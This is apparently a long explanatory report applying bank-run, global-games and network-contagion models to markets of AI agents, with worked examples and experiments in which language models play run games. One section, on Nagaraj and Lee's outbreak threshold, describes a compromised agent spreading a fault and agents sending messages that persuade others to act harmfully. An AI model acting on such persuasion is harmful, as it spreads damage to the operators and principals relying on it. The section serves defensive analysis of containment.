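Two bounds follow directly. Below θ = 1/*R*, waiting pays less than one unit even if nobody else redeems, so all active investors redeem. The upper bound is the level at which waiting pays exactly one unit even though all the other active investors redeem:

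(1/*R*) × (*N* − (*A* − 1)) / (*N* − (*A* − 1)(1 + λ))

Above the upper bound, every investor waits. Between the bounds, an investor should do whatever it expects the others to do, and if everybody can see θ, a run and no run are both possible.

In a fund with ten investors, five of them active, an illiquidity of 0.5 and *R* = 2, the bounds are 0.50 and 0.75. If the fundamentals are 0.55, inside the range, an active investor who waits can expect the following.

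| Other investors who redeem | Share of the stake left | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 0.944 | 1.039 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.733 |

The fund is viable because investors earn 10% more if they all wait than if they redeem. But if just two others redeem, an investor who waits loses money.

Now suppose each investor has only its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. Anand and colleagues show that the game then has a single equilibrium in which investors all use the same cut-off, redeeming if their reading is below it. The cut-off is *A* divided by the product of *R* and the sum of the shares in the table's second column. Here that is 5 / (2 × 4.272), or about 0.585. If the readings are accurate enough, all five active investors redeem from the fund at 0.55, even though it is viable.

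A fund with θ = 0.65 survives, although it could either survive or fail if θ were public. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of a bank, and the cut-off is higher for banks with more debt or less cash.

Anand and colleagues also prove that the results hold if θ is instead the probability that the fund pays *R* rather than nothing. That version is closer to a supplier that either delivers or doesn't. The proof assumes that investors care only about average payoffs, but a principal who dislikes risk would want its agent to leave sooner.

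### Why small differences in information settle the outcome

A little inaccuracy turns two possible outcomes into one, which seems odd. Carlsson and van Damme discovered this effect in 1993 in a general class of games, and Morris and Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998. Economists call the method global games. Goldstein and Pauzner extended it to bank runs, which needed a new proof because the incentive to withdraw rises as more depositors withdraw but stops rising before all of them have.

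An investor with a reading well below 0.50 redeems whatever the others do. An investor whose reading is exactly 0.50 knows that the other four have readings scattered around the same true value, so its own is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest among the five. If everyone with a lower reading redeems, it should therefore give equal weight to zero, one, two, three or four others redeeming.

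The average of the shares in the table is 0.854. With θ at 0.50, waiting is worth 0.854 × 2 × 0.50 = 0.854 units, and redeeming is worth one. So this investor redeems, and so do investors with slightly higher readings. An investor at 0.55 therefore has reason to worry that all of them will redeem. By the same calculation, its payoff from waiting is 0.940, so it redeems too. The same reasoning applies to higher readings up to 0.585, where waiting and redeeming are worth the same.

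Similar reasoning applies from the highest readings down. An investor with a reading well above 0.75 waits whatever the others do. At 0.75, waiting is worth 1.282 units on average even if everyone with a lower reading redeems, so this investor waits too. Investors with slightly lower readings can expect this, so they also wait, and the chain continues down to 0.585. The two chains meet there, so only one outcome is possible.

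The buyer who treated every number of leavers as equally likely was using the belief of an investor at the cut-off. That investor's belief follows from not knowing how their own reading ranks among the others, rather than from ignorance alone.

Goldstein and Pauzner stress that the extreme ranges can be very small and still start both chains, and that the likelihood of a run does not depend on exactly where those ranges lie. The run on the fund at 0.55 is still a panic, because every investor would have waited if it had been sure the others would too. Fundamentals decide the outcome by coordinating the investors' expectations. This fits a historical record in which runs tend to follow bad news, but it does not imply that the news alone justified them.

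The method also answers much of Rajan and Ruaño's complaint about sunspots, since it gives a supervisor something to measure. Anand and colleagues treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under that assumption, and with very accurate readings, the fund in the example has a 58.5% chance of a run. Cases where closing the fund is efficient account for 50 percentage points of that, and panic accounts for the other 8.5. A real fund would need a realistic distribution of θ, but the calculation would be the same.

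### When everyone sees the same news

Both chains work only if investors are unsure what the others have seen. Suppose a marketplace displays the fund's θ of 0.55 to everyone. Then no investor suspects that another has seen a value below 0.50, so nothing forces anyone to redeem first. But no investor can be sure that the others will wait, so the fund again has two possible outcomes.

Even an inexact public signal can have this effect. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models investors who each receive a private signal and also see a public one. It draws on a 2002 result by Hellwig, which shows that several equilibria can return when the public signal is precise enough compared with the private ones. Investors then give most weight to the signal they all see, and each knows that the others do the same. They can treat a small drop in it as a cue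 to leave together, and a steady value as a cue to stay.

The fifteen buyers are in this position because they all see the same exact books. Global games therefore do not predict whether they will run. The 40% figure would have special significance only if each buyer had its own private estimate of the broker's health.

An operator would be hasty to publish less, because public accounts can also show that a party is above the upper bound, where holders have no reason to run. Hiding those accounts would bring back the freeze that Akerlof described. Publication is riskiest for parties in the middle range, where holders learn from an accurate figure that the party can survive only if they stay.

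More similar information does not always lead to more runs. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) gives a counterexample in which two players each see a private signal and decide whether to stay with a bank or run. A player who stays while the other runs loses. Once the correlation between the signals passes a certain level, the equilibrium with the most running disappears, and the largest expected number of runners falls. The counterexample has only two players and needs some asymmetry in their prior beliefs or their information.

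### Promises that fall due at different times

In these games, everyone decides at once. Sellers who have given a buyer agent credit usually can't, because their bills fall due on different days. A seller whose bill is due today has to consider all the sellers whose bills fall due before its own next chance to leave. Spreading out the dates may therefore be less safe than it seems, even if no single day's demands can sink the buyer.

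*Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2009) analyses this problem for a firm that funds a long-lived asset with short-term loans. The loans expire at different times. When one expires, its lender either renews it or asks for repayment. The asset's value changes from day to day, and everyone can see it. If the firm can't replace the lenders who leave, it has to sell the asset at a discount.

This model also has a single cut-off, but without private information. Suppose the asset is losing value steadily. Eventually it will be worth so little that every lender whose loan expires will leave. A lender whose loan expires just before that point can foresee this and leaves too, which gives the lender before it a reason to leave. This reasoning works backwards in time, whereas the earlier reasoning worked through neighbouring readings. It also holds when the value moves up and down at random, as long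 as it could eventually reach the extremes.

He and Xiong show that two outcomes become possible again if all the loans expire on the same day or if the asset's value never changes. An operator who moved every bill to the end of the month, perhaps to simplify accounting, would bring back the problem of everyone deciding at once.

Lenders who can foresee each other's departures also leave early. In He and Xiong's baseline example, the average loan lasts about 37 days, the asset lasts five years on average, and a forced sale brings 60% of its value. Lenders stop renewing when the asset is worth less than 1.59 times the debt, while the firm is still far from insolvent.

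He and Xiong describe how lenders reach such a level as a "rat race". If the expected price in a forced sale drops, each lender wants a bigger safety margin before renewing. Each knows that the others want the same, which makes the firm riskier to lend to, so each asks for an even bigger margin. The cut-off ends up much higher than the first adjustment would suggest. When the forced-sale price falls from 70% of the asset's value to 30%, the cut-off rises from 1.36 times the debt to 3.18 times. A single lender holding all the debt would not be in such a race, and would always renew if a forced sale were costly enough.

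Shorter loans do not remove the problem. As the length of the loans shrinks towards zero while lenders still decide at different moments, the cut-off approaches the level at which a forced sale would just repay the whole debt, which is 1.67 times the debt in the baseline example. Agents that renew credit every few seconds, but not in the same second, come close to this limit. A party that depends on them would need enough assets to repay everyone in a fire sale. The broker does not have enough, because its assets would raise 13.9 units in a fire sale and it owes 15 units of balances.

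When loans last longer and the asset's value is volatile, lenders may leave a firm that could repay all of them today from a fire sale, because it might not be able to when their next loans expire. The 2012 journal version, *Dynamic debt runs*, adds that with high enough volatility, longer loans or temporary support for the firm can make runs worse. A longer loan leaves more time for the asset to lose value and for other lenders to leave. Remedies that seem obvious when a party's books are fixed and visible may therefore backfire when its finances change quickly.

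### What changes when the players are machines

None of these formulas is specific to people, but an operator has to change the inputs to apply them to AI agents. At least four of the inputs are likely to have different values.

**Speed.** Danielsson and Uthemann add AI investors to a global game in which a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches the system's resilience. Staying costs *c* and earns *b* if there is no crisis. If every attempt to leave succeeds, the cut-off is *c*/*b*. They then assume that human investors who try to leave succeed only with probability *p*, while AI investors always succeed. If AI investors make up a share μ of the total, the cut-off becomes:

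(*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

The bracketed term is the share of investors who would get out if everybody tried. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.5 and humans manage to get out 60% of the time. The cut-off is 0.30 if all investors are human and 0.40 if AI investors make up half the market. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the second, even though nobody's preferences or information had changed.

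The formula may overstate the effect where an operator limits withdrawals. It treats every AI agent as certain to get a refund, but the broker can pay at most nine, however quickly fifteen agents ask. Speed improves an agent's chances only when some of the others are slower. If all the agents are equally fast, greater speed only shortens the run.

In the redemption game, investors who never redeem protect the fund. If only three of the ten investors are active, the cut-off is 0.532, and the fund at 0.55 survives. The cut-off rises to 0.585 with five active investors and to 0.629 with six. When principals hand their balances to attentive agents, passive investors become active, which makes the fund more fragile.

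If the effort of asking for a refund is equivalent to a loss of 0.05 units for a human buyer, the broker's break-even chance of failure also rises, from 39% to 56%. An agent can file the same request with almost no effort, so the break-even chance stays near 39%.

**Accuracy.** Better private readings do not move the cut-off in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, but they make the outcome more extreme. In the redemption game, if readings can be wrong by up to 0.05, on average about 85% of active investors redeem from the fund at 0.55 and about 35% from a fund at 0.60, which is above the cut-off. If readings can be wrong by only 0.01, all of them redeem from the weaker fund and none from the stronger one. Accurate agents would spare healthy parties some pointless withdrawals, but there would be fewer partial runs to warn of trouble. Danielsson and Uthemann note that AI's advantage in accuracy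 may not extend to crises unlike any before.

Agents built on similar models and fed by the same data services may rely more on public information and less on their own. In Danielsson and Uthemann's terms, private noise rises relative to public noise, and several outcomes become possible again. This works against the previous point, because better private information helps to narrow the possible outcomes to one, while better shared information helps to make several possible. Which effect is stronger depends on where the improvement comes from. An agent that inspects a supplier's deliveries itself adds private information, but one that subscribes to the same rating feed as every other agent does not.

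An operator could measure some of these inputs from logs that show how quickly agents act, how many ever withdraw, and which data services they query before withdrawing. The values of *p* and μ above are illustrations that Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate from a real market.

### Beliefs that the theory cannot supply

The calculations show what an agent should do given its belief about the others, but only some show what that belief should be. In a global game, an investor at the cut-off treats every number of leavers as equally likely because it knows how the readings arise, works through both chains of reasoning and trusts the others to do the same. An agent that skips any of these steps could hold a different belief, and it would find nothing in the other party's books to show that the belief was wrong.

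Humans may base their expectations on habit, conversation or memories of earlier panics. An agent has its training, its instructions and whatever its principal has let it read, and the formulas include none of these. Changing the model or rewording an instruction could shift an agent's expectations even if every balance in the market stayed the same.

An operator also cannot assume that identical agents will hold identical beliefs. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which copies of one language model with the same instructions disagreed about what the others would do when fundamentals were in the middle range. Giving each copy a slightly different private reading of the fundamentals brought their beliefs closer together, as the theory of global games would suggest.

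## Tracing how distrust passes from one agent to the next

The broker and the redemption fund each faced holders who had nothing else at stake. In a larger market, holders have usually made promises of their own, so one run can set off another. For example, a seller that gives credit to a buyer agent may itself owe money to a data supplier. If the buyer fails, the data supplier has reason to worry about the seller.

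### Lenders who are also borrowers

*Financial crises and the evaporation of trust* (Anand, Gai and Marsili, 2009) models a market in which every party both borrows and lends, and all loans are the same size. A party owes *l* loans, has made *b* loans to others and holds cash worth *b*₀ loans. It defaults if more than *b* + *b*₀ of its lenders withdraw early.

A lender that withdraws neither gains nor loses, while one that stays gains 1 − *c* if the party survives and loses *c* if it defaults. The number *c* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the loss from staying when too many others leave.

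As in the redemption game, a lender at the cut-off gives equal weight to every possible number of withdrawals. There are *l* + 1 possibilities, from none to all, and the party survives *b* + *b*₀ + 1 of them. Staying is worthwhile only if that fraction is at least *c*, so lenders withdraw when:

*c*(*l* + 1) > *b* + *b*₀ + 1

Suppose *c* is 0.65 and a party owes nine loans, has made five loans to others and holds one unit of cash. The left side is 6.5 and the right side is 7, so the party's lenders stay. Then one of its five borrowers defaults. The right side drops to 6, and all nine lenders withdraw, even though the party has not missed a payment.

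The party now defaults, and each of its nine lenders loses a loan from its assets. Any lender in the same position as the party was is now below the default threshold too. A lender with two units of cash instead of one would survive this loss, but not a second.

In the model, news of a party's position reaches lenders at random times, and they act only when they get it, so distrust spreads as fast as the news does. A party's failure also cancels its borrowers' debts to it, which makes those borrowers safer. A real liquidator would normally collect those debts, so the model may understate the damage.

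### Dense and sparse markets

Parties in the model keep making new loans as old ones mature. If nobody withdrew early, the number of loans per party would depend only on how long loans last. When *c* is low, the number stays close to that level. When *c* is high, lenders withdraw from most parties before those parties have built up many loans, so the market stays sparse.

For values in between, both states can persist if loans last long enough. A party with many outstanding loans seldom falls below the threshold by chance, but one with only a few often does, and its default removes loans from others.

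Anand, Gai and Marsili give an approximate formula for this, but warn that it cannot locate the tipping points accurately. The table shows its results for a market where each party holds one unit of cash and takes out one new loan per period, loans last 100 periods on average, and lenders get news of each party twice per period.

| Loss from staying when others leave (*c*) | Loans per party if the market starts dense | Loans per party if it starts sparse |
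|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 99 | 4.5 |
| 0.60 | 94 | 3.6 |
| 0.65 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

As *c* rises, a dense market barely changes until *c* is a little above 0.61, and then it collapses to between three and four loans per party. The loans return only when *c* falls to about 0.50. Restoring trust in this model therefore takes better conditions than those under which it was lost, a dependence on history that economists and physicists call hysteresis.

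The change is sudden only if loans are long compared with the time between pieces of news. With short loans, the market thins out gradually as *c* rises. But a seller that gives a month's credit and checks the buyer's balance every hour has about 720 chances to reconsider. An agent market could easily end up with this combination, because long credit is convenient and checking takes little effort.

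### Ratings that fall because they are falling

The model in *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* has no loans. da Gama Batista and colleagues give each party a single number, *h*, for how trustworthy it appears:

*h* = *h*₀ + *f* *s* *k* tanh(*a*/*s*) + *d* × min(0, Δ*h*)

The first term, *h*₀, is the party's own quality. The second is what it gains from its *k* partners, where *a* is their average trustworthiness and *f* is the share they pass on. The tanh function flattens out, so partners far more trustworthy than the level *s* add little extra. The third term represents panic. If the party's trustworthiness has just dropped, it falls by a further *d* times that drop, but a rise adds nothing extra.

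A small calculation with *f* = 1 and *s* = 5, the values in the simulations, shows how strong the panic term can be. A party with a quality of 1 and four partners who average 2 has a trustworthiness of 8.6. If one partner leaves and the others stay, its trustworthiness should settle at 6.7. It first dips to 5.3 if *d* is 0.5, but if *d* is 2, it drops to 2.9, then −4.7, then −8.5 before recovering, because each drop counts as fresh bad news in the next step.

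In the model, the other partners may not stay that long. Each step picks a pair of parties. If they already have a link, it breaks with probability 1/(1 + *z*). If they don't, they form one with probability (*r*/*N*) × *z*/(1 + *z*), where *r* is the appetite for new business and *N* is the number of parties. The value of *z* depends on the average trustworthiness of the whole market and on the gap between the two parties:

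*z* = exp(α × market average − β × gap)

A link is therefore less likely to break when the market's average trust is high, and more likely to break when the two parties' trust ratings are far apart. With α and β both at 1 and a market average of 2, two equally trusted parties break their link 12% of the time when picked. If their ratings differ by 4, they break it 88% of the time.

The simulations again produce a dense, trusting state and a sparse, distrustful one. Both are possible for a wide range of β and *d*, and the outcome depends on whether the network started full or empty. A third state can exist, in which parties distrust each other but stay connected because they meet often and distrust does little to stop them trading. An operator who only counted links would mistake this third state for a healthy market.

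In networks of up to about 100 parties, trust can collapse without an outside cause. Links break at random, and occasionally several break at once, which lowers average trustworthiness and makes further breaks more likely. In one run with 100 parties and strong panic, the network kept switching between the two states, collapsing abruptly and recovering gradually.

In larger networks, random events average out, and the chance of a spontaneous switch shrinks exponentially with size. A large network therefore tends to stay in its current state until something changes for everyone. When da Gama Batista and colleagues slowly lowered and then raised every party's own quality, the dense network broke up at one level and re-formed only at a clearly higher one.

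If the model is roughly right, an operator with a few dozen active agents could see trust collapse and never find an agent that caused it. A market with 100,000 agents would be safe from such accidents only if the agents decided to leave independently of each other. Agents that run on the same AI model may drop partners at the same time, so their market could behave like a much smaller one.

### Ratings, credentials and delegation

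Both models can describe an agent market if we replace their terms.

| In the models | In an agent market |
|---|---|
| Loans a party owes | Prepaid balances it has taken and bills it has not paid |
| Loans a party has made | Its own prepaid balances and unpaid invoices |
| News about a party | A balance feed, an audit result or a payment on a public ledger |
| Own quality | Test results and credentials |
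| Trust passed on by partners | Ratings from well-rated agents, or a place on their lists of approved suppliers |
| Panic | A rule that drops a supplier when its score or order volume falls |
| A link | Permission to buy from another agent or delegate work to it |

The match is closest for credit and prepaid balances, where an agent's departure takes money from the others, and weaker for ratings. A rating system has a peer term only if its designer weights each review by the reviewer's standing, and a panic term only if agents watch the trend in ratings as well as their level. An operator can check the code for both. Agents might also score each other without any official system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes "implicit social scoring" among the patterns that could emerge, though it derives this from a scenario, not an experiment.

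The trustworthiness model fits delegation less well because delegation runs in one direction and the model's links have none. If a travel agent passes a hotel booking to a second agent, the second agent's failure harms the travel agent, but losing the travel agent may hardly affect the second. Parties in the model also prefer partners of similar standing, whereas a buyer agent would presumably choose the best-rated seller it could afford.

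Neither model includes prices. A link either exists or doesn't, so a worried lender cannot ask for more interest and a worried buyer cannot ask for a discount. Nobody has calibrated either model to AI agents, so an operator cannot use their numbers to locate a real tipping point.

### The interbank market in 2007 and 2008

Both papers cite the same real episode. Banks routinely lend to each other without collateral. According to Anand, Gai and Marsili, before the crisis they charged about 0.1 percentage points extra on a one-month loan to cover the risk that the borrower would fail. On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped valuing three funds that held American subprime mortgages. By September the premium had risen to around one percentage point.

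In November 2007 the American mortgage company Freddie Mac announced losses, and in January 2008 Société Générale revealed that one trader's fraud had cost it heavily. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The premium rose to more than thirty times its level before the crisis. Da Gama Batista and colleagues report that a related measure, the gap between three-month interbank rates and American government bills, reached 4.57 percentage points on 10 October, against a long-term average of 0.30.

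The sequence resembles the 2009 model, in which news about one party after another makes lenders withdraw across the market. Anand, Gai and Marsili also see hysteresis in how long central banks had to keep interest rates very low afterwards. That evidence is weak, because a deep recession would have kept rates low even if banks had trusted each other again.

*Stressed not Frozen* (Afonso, Kovner and Schoar, 2010) found that lending in the American market for overnight loans between banks did not contract dramatically, so "freeze" is also too strong a word for this part of the market. Rates did rise, and the market did not expand to replace the other funding that banks had lost. In the two days after Lehman's bankruptcy, lenders paid more attention to who was borrowing. Large banks that were performing poorly paid 0.24 percentage points more and borrowed 1% less on average. Afonso and colleagues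 conclude that worry about particular borrowers mattered more than hoarding of cash.

These lenders kept lending to weaker borrowers at higher interest rates, which neither model allows for. Loan length may explain some of the difference, because an overnight lender can reconsider the next day and a three-month lender can't. AI agents might likewise avoid an all-or-nothing collapse if they can change what they charge for credit and keep its term short. A rule such as "stop dealing with any supplier rated below 4" doesn't allow that middle course.

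### Not knowing who is exposed

A party can also pull back when none of its partners is in trouble. In *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity*, Caballero and Simsek (2013) arrange banks in a circle, where each bank owes money to the next. One bank must suddenly pay out a large sum. If it can't, it defaults on the next bank, which may then default on the one after. Every bank knows which bank owes it money and which bank is in trouble, but not who owes whom in the rest of the circle.

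In this example, 20 banks each have 0.2 units of cash and assets worth 0.8 units at a fair price. Banks can sell these assets to each other, but if they all try to sell at once, only outsiders are left to buy, and they pay half price. Each bank can then raise only 0.6 units instead of 1.

| Payment the troubled bank must make | If banks know the whole circle | If banks know only who owes them money |
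|---|---|---|
| 1.1 units | 1 fails, 2 pull back | 1 fails, 2 pull back |
| 1.9 units | 1 fails, 2 pull back | Either the same, or 3 fail and 20 pull back |
| 2.1 units | 2 fail, 3 pull back | 3 fail, 20 pull back |

Banks that pull back sell assets and hold on to cash. A bank that is neither in trouble nor owed money by the troubled bank cannot tell how close it is to that bank, so it acts as if it were as close as it could be. As long as only the original bank can fail, it would be safe even there. Once a second bank might fail, no distant bank can rule out being next, and all 20 pull back. Their sales cause an extra failure. With a payment of 1.9 units, either outcome can sustain itself, because the retreat causes the low prices that justify it.

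Caballero and Simsek assume that banks plan for the worst case, though they say ordinary risk aversion would be enough. The chain of failures stays short even in the bad outcome, and the harm comes mainly from healthy banks that stop buying.

Delegation creates the same kind of ignorance, because a buyer agent knows which seller it paid but usually not which other agents that seller relies on. A public blockchain shows some payments but not unpaid bills, contracts or balances inside a shared wallet platform. An agent could look further along the chain of suppliers than a human would bother to, but this helps only if the information exists somewhere the agent can read it.

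Distrust can spread even between parties that have no link to each other. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) calls this "guilt by similarity". When one enterprise fails, people begin to doubt similar ones. This happens only when the parties' assets tend to lose value together and outsiders are unsure what those assets are worth or who holds them. If a broker failed because its computing contracts had lost value, buyers at every similar broker would have reason to check their balances.

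### When more links help and when they hurt

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that whether it is safer for each agent to deal with fewer others depends on the size of the loss. In the paper's model, each of *n* banks earns *a* in the short term and must first pay *v* to outsiders, such as depositors and staff, which leaves it *a* − *v* to spare. The critical size for a loss at one bank is *n*(*a* − *v*), the total spare money in the system.

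Suppose ten banks each have one unit to spare, so the critical size is 10. They owe each other large amounts, and assets sold early bring in nothing. The failure counts below include the bank that suffers the original loss.

| Who owes whom | Failures after a loss of 8 | Failures after a loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other bank equally | 1 | 10 |
| Each bank owes only the next one in a ring | 7 | 10 |
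| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

The fully linked network does best after a loss of 8 because nine banks share the damage and each can afford its part, but a loss of 12 spreads through the same links and brings down all ten. Separate groups do worse than full links after the smaller loss but protect half the banks from the larger one. More of the larger loss then falls on the failed banks' outside creditors, such as depositors.

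An operator that wants to split an agent market into groups has to decide which losses to prepare for. Splitting the market also shifts losses without removing them, and the outside creditors who bear them may be households or small firms.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show how to find the bank that would do the most damage if it suffered a large loss. They define the "harmonic distance" from one bank to another as the average number of steps it takes to get there by moving repeatedly from a bank to one that owes it money, choosing larger debts more often. The most dangerous bank is the one with the shortest distances from all the others, which is not necessarily the one with the most links. The results assume that all banks owe and are owed the same total, which would poorly describe a market where a few wallet platforms serve everyone.

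### A threshold for outbreaks

The most direct work on AI agents is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They study how far a fault can spread through a group of agents. One agent is compromised, for example by an attacker, and the fault passes along each of its links with a fixed probability. It then spreads the same way from every agent it reaches.

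What matters is the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a link transmits the fault. Nagaraj and Lee call this the branching ratio. Below 1, each affected agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Above 1, it can reach a fixed share *S* of the whole group, where:

*S* = 1 − exp(−branching ratio × *S*)

A large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents when the ratio is 1.2, 64% when it is 1.6, and about 80% when it is 2. Even above the threshold, an outbreak that starts at a random agent may die out early. The chance that it grows large is also *S*, the fraction of agents that a large outbreak reaches.

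Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits the damage. With a ratio of 2 and four equal groups, a fault that starts in one place reaches at most about 20% of all agents. But the divisions don't contain a fault that starts in every group at once, such as a false report in a data feed they all use.

An agent that cannot break into another may still send messages that persuade it to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee treat messages as a second set of links and add the branching ratio for messages to the ratio for technical links. A group with a technical ratio of 0.8 looks safe, but if messages add 0.4, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak becomes possible. If the ratio for messages alone is above 1, dividing up only the technical links no longer limits an outbreak. Adding the ratios assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the fault through both kinds of link. Without that assumption,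 a large outbreak is possible only if the larger of the two ratios exceeds 1 by itself.

The monograph covers faults and attacks, but its arithmetic also applies to withdrawals. An operator could estimate how many partners each agent has and how often one agent's departure from a supplier prompts a partner to leave too. Warnings that agents send each other would count as messages. A ratio close to 1 would be a reason to act.

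A ratio below 1 would be less reassuring, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that each link transmits independently, whereas withdrawals tend to build on each other. The lender with two units of cash in the earlier example survived one default and failed at the second. An operator who had seen only single defaults would measure a transmission rate of zero for such lenders until two partners failed together.

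Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and call calibration the main unsolved problem. They also assume that links form at random, which affects the exact position of the threshold but has little effect on whether one exists.

### Mapping the dependencies

An operator can use these results without trusting any model's exact numbers, by drawing a map of who depends on whom and testing it.

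1. Draw an arrow for every promise in the inventory, from the party that owes to the party that holds the claim. Mark the amount and how soon the holder can leave.
2. Add arrows where one party relies on another without being owed money, such as delegated work, endorsements and certificates.
3. List what each party uses to operate: its stablecoin, wallet platform, bank, payment facilitator, AI model, instructions, data feeds, tools and login credentials. Draw every shared supplier as a party of its own, with a link to each user.
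4. Work out which losses would push each party past its tipping point.
5. Remove one party and write off what it owed. Remove any others that this pushes past their tipping points, and repeat until no more fall. Do this for every party and every shared supplier, then for pairs.
6. Record which of these links the agents themselves can see.

The third step matters most for parties that look unrelated. Nagaraj and Lee recommend keeping a similar register of the models, instructions, tools and credentials that agents share, because two otherwise identical agents are safer as a pair if they run on different models.

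A problem at a shared supplier can make a broker fail after fewer refunds. At the start, the broker with fifteen buyers could pay eight refunds and failed at the ninth. Suppose it keeps its 1.125 units of cash with a wallet platform that several other brokers also use. If the platform freezes withdrawals but will eventually return the money, the broker has to cancel contracts to pay even the first refund, and it becomes insolvent at the seventh. If the money is gone for good, it becomes insolvent at the second. Every other broker that uses the platform weakens on the same day, although none of them owes the others anything.

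In the fifth step, the operator should remove pairs as well as single parties because of lenders like the one with two units of cash. With hundreds of parties, there are too many pairs to check by hand, but a computer can test them all quickly. The operator should also compare each group's total spare money with the largest loss it could plausibly suffer, to see whether more links inside the group would help or hurt.

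The sixth step shows where agents might pull back because they don't know whether a failure can reach them. If the map shows that it cannot reach a group, the operator can tell that group, giving it the information that Caballero and Simsek's distant banks lacked. The operator must be right, though, and must also say something about the groups that the failure can reach, because their members may take silence as a warning.

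No operator will see every link. Principals may refuse to reveal their contracts, and some debts will be on other platforms. The operator can mark those parties as unknown and test the map twice, once as if they had no hidden debts and once as if they had large ones. If the results differ greatly, those contracts are the ones to ask about first. Agents can open new credit lines in seconds, so the arrows for debts need constant updating. Shared suppliers change more slowly, so they are a sensible place to start.

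## Testing how AI agents behave in a run

A map of dependencies and a list of tipping points don't show what the agents expect of each other. To find out, an operator has to put agents in a market under pressure and watch what they do. Three research teams have done this with language models. In one experiment most of the simulated banks failed, while in another the investors behaved almost as theory predicts. Much of the difference in results comes from how the teams designed their tests.

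### Seven models in three games

Fu and colleagues, whose bank supplied the numbers for the broker and its fifteen buyers, tested seven language models in September 2026. Two came from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and four from Chinese developers. Each model played three games five times, with copies of itself in every seat.

In the bank-run game, depositors could not communicate. Each round, they saw the bank's cash, its long-term assets, its remaining deposits and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round. Each depositor then stated a probability of withdrawing, and a random draw based on that probability determined whether it withdrew.

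In the debt game, a borrower owes money to eight creditors. Two of the loans first fall due in each of rounds one, three, five and seven. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or renew the loan for one round. The borrower has almost no cash, its first assets mature in round four, and any asset it sells earlier brings in 70% of face value.

The third game is crowdfunding. Fifteen backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs fourteen. If the project has not launched by the end of round nine, the backers get their pledges back and lose only some interest.

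| Model | Bank survived | Borrower paid everyone | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
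| Share of all episodes that failed | 77% | 83% | 23% |

In these results, the agents had no mechanism to help them commit to staying. Every bank and borrower could have paid in full if the agents had stayed.

The crowdfunding backers also hesitated, pledging an average of only 6.3 of the 14 units after one round. But a backer who waits takes nothing from the others, so backers had time to change their minds, and successful projects launched in round 3.4 on average. Borrowers didn't have that time, and 26 of the 29 that failed did so before their first assets matured.

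A borrower in the debt game also fails after far fewer withdrawals than the bank in the bank-run game. The debt game's balance sheet implies that the borrower becomes insolvent if any two of the eight creditors take their money before round four, whereas the bank can lose eight of its fifteen depositors without failing. The two failure rates are similar, but it took much less nervousness among creditors to make a borrower fail.

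No model was steady in every game. When DeepSeek's agents were depositors, the bank always survived, but when they were creditors, the borrower always failed. Claude's agents did better as creditors than any other model's, but as backers they never launched a project. An operator therefore can't certify a model as steady in general by testing it in only one kind of market.

Each model played only five episodes. Fu and colleagues calculate that a model that lost all five could still have a true survival rate as high as 43%, and one that won all five could have a rate as low as 57%. DeepSeek probably differs from the four models that never saved the bank, but five episodes are too few to rank Qwen and MiniMax against the rest.

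Better terms for the bank helped surprisingly little. Four of the models (Terra, Claude, GLM and Qwen) played under three sets of terms. The bank survived 1 of 20 episodes under the original terms, 3 of 20 under better terms with higher asset returns and more cash, and none under tighter terms. A buyer who considers every possible number of leavers equally likely should stay under the better terms, but most of these models left.

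### Investors that learn from their losses

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor in the mutual-fund redemption game. Their fund has fifty investors, thirty of them active. With these numbers, the middle range of fundamentals runs from 0.50 to about 0.77, and in that range an investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

The first kind of investor uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method related to those that trading firms use. It starts with no information about the fund. For each level of fundamentals, it keeps a running estimate of the payoff from redeeming and another of the payoff from staying. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. After each play, it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Training lasted 500,000 plays.

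When the fund paid a predictable return, these learners coordinated perfectly. They all redeemed below about 0.56 and all stayed in the fund above it. This threshold is close to the 0.57 cut-off that global games theory gives for this fund.

Anand and colleagues then added default risk by having the fund pay two units with a probability equal to its fundamentals, and otherwise nothing. In theory this should change nothing, but the learners redeemed from funds with fundamentals as high as about 0.85, where staying pays more on average even if every other active investor leaves. Anand and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" outcome.

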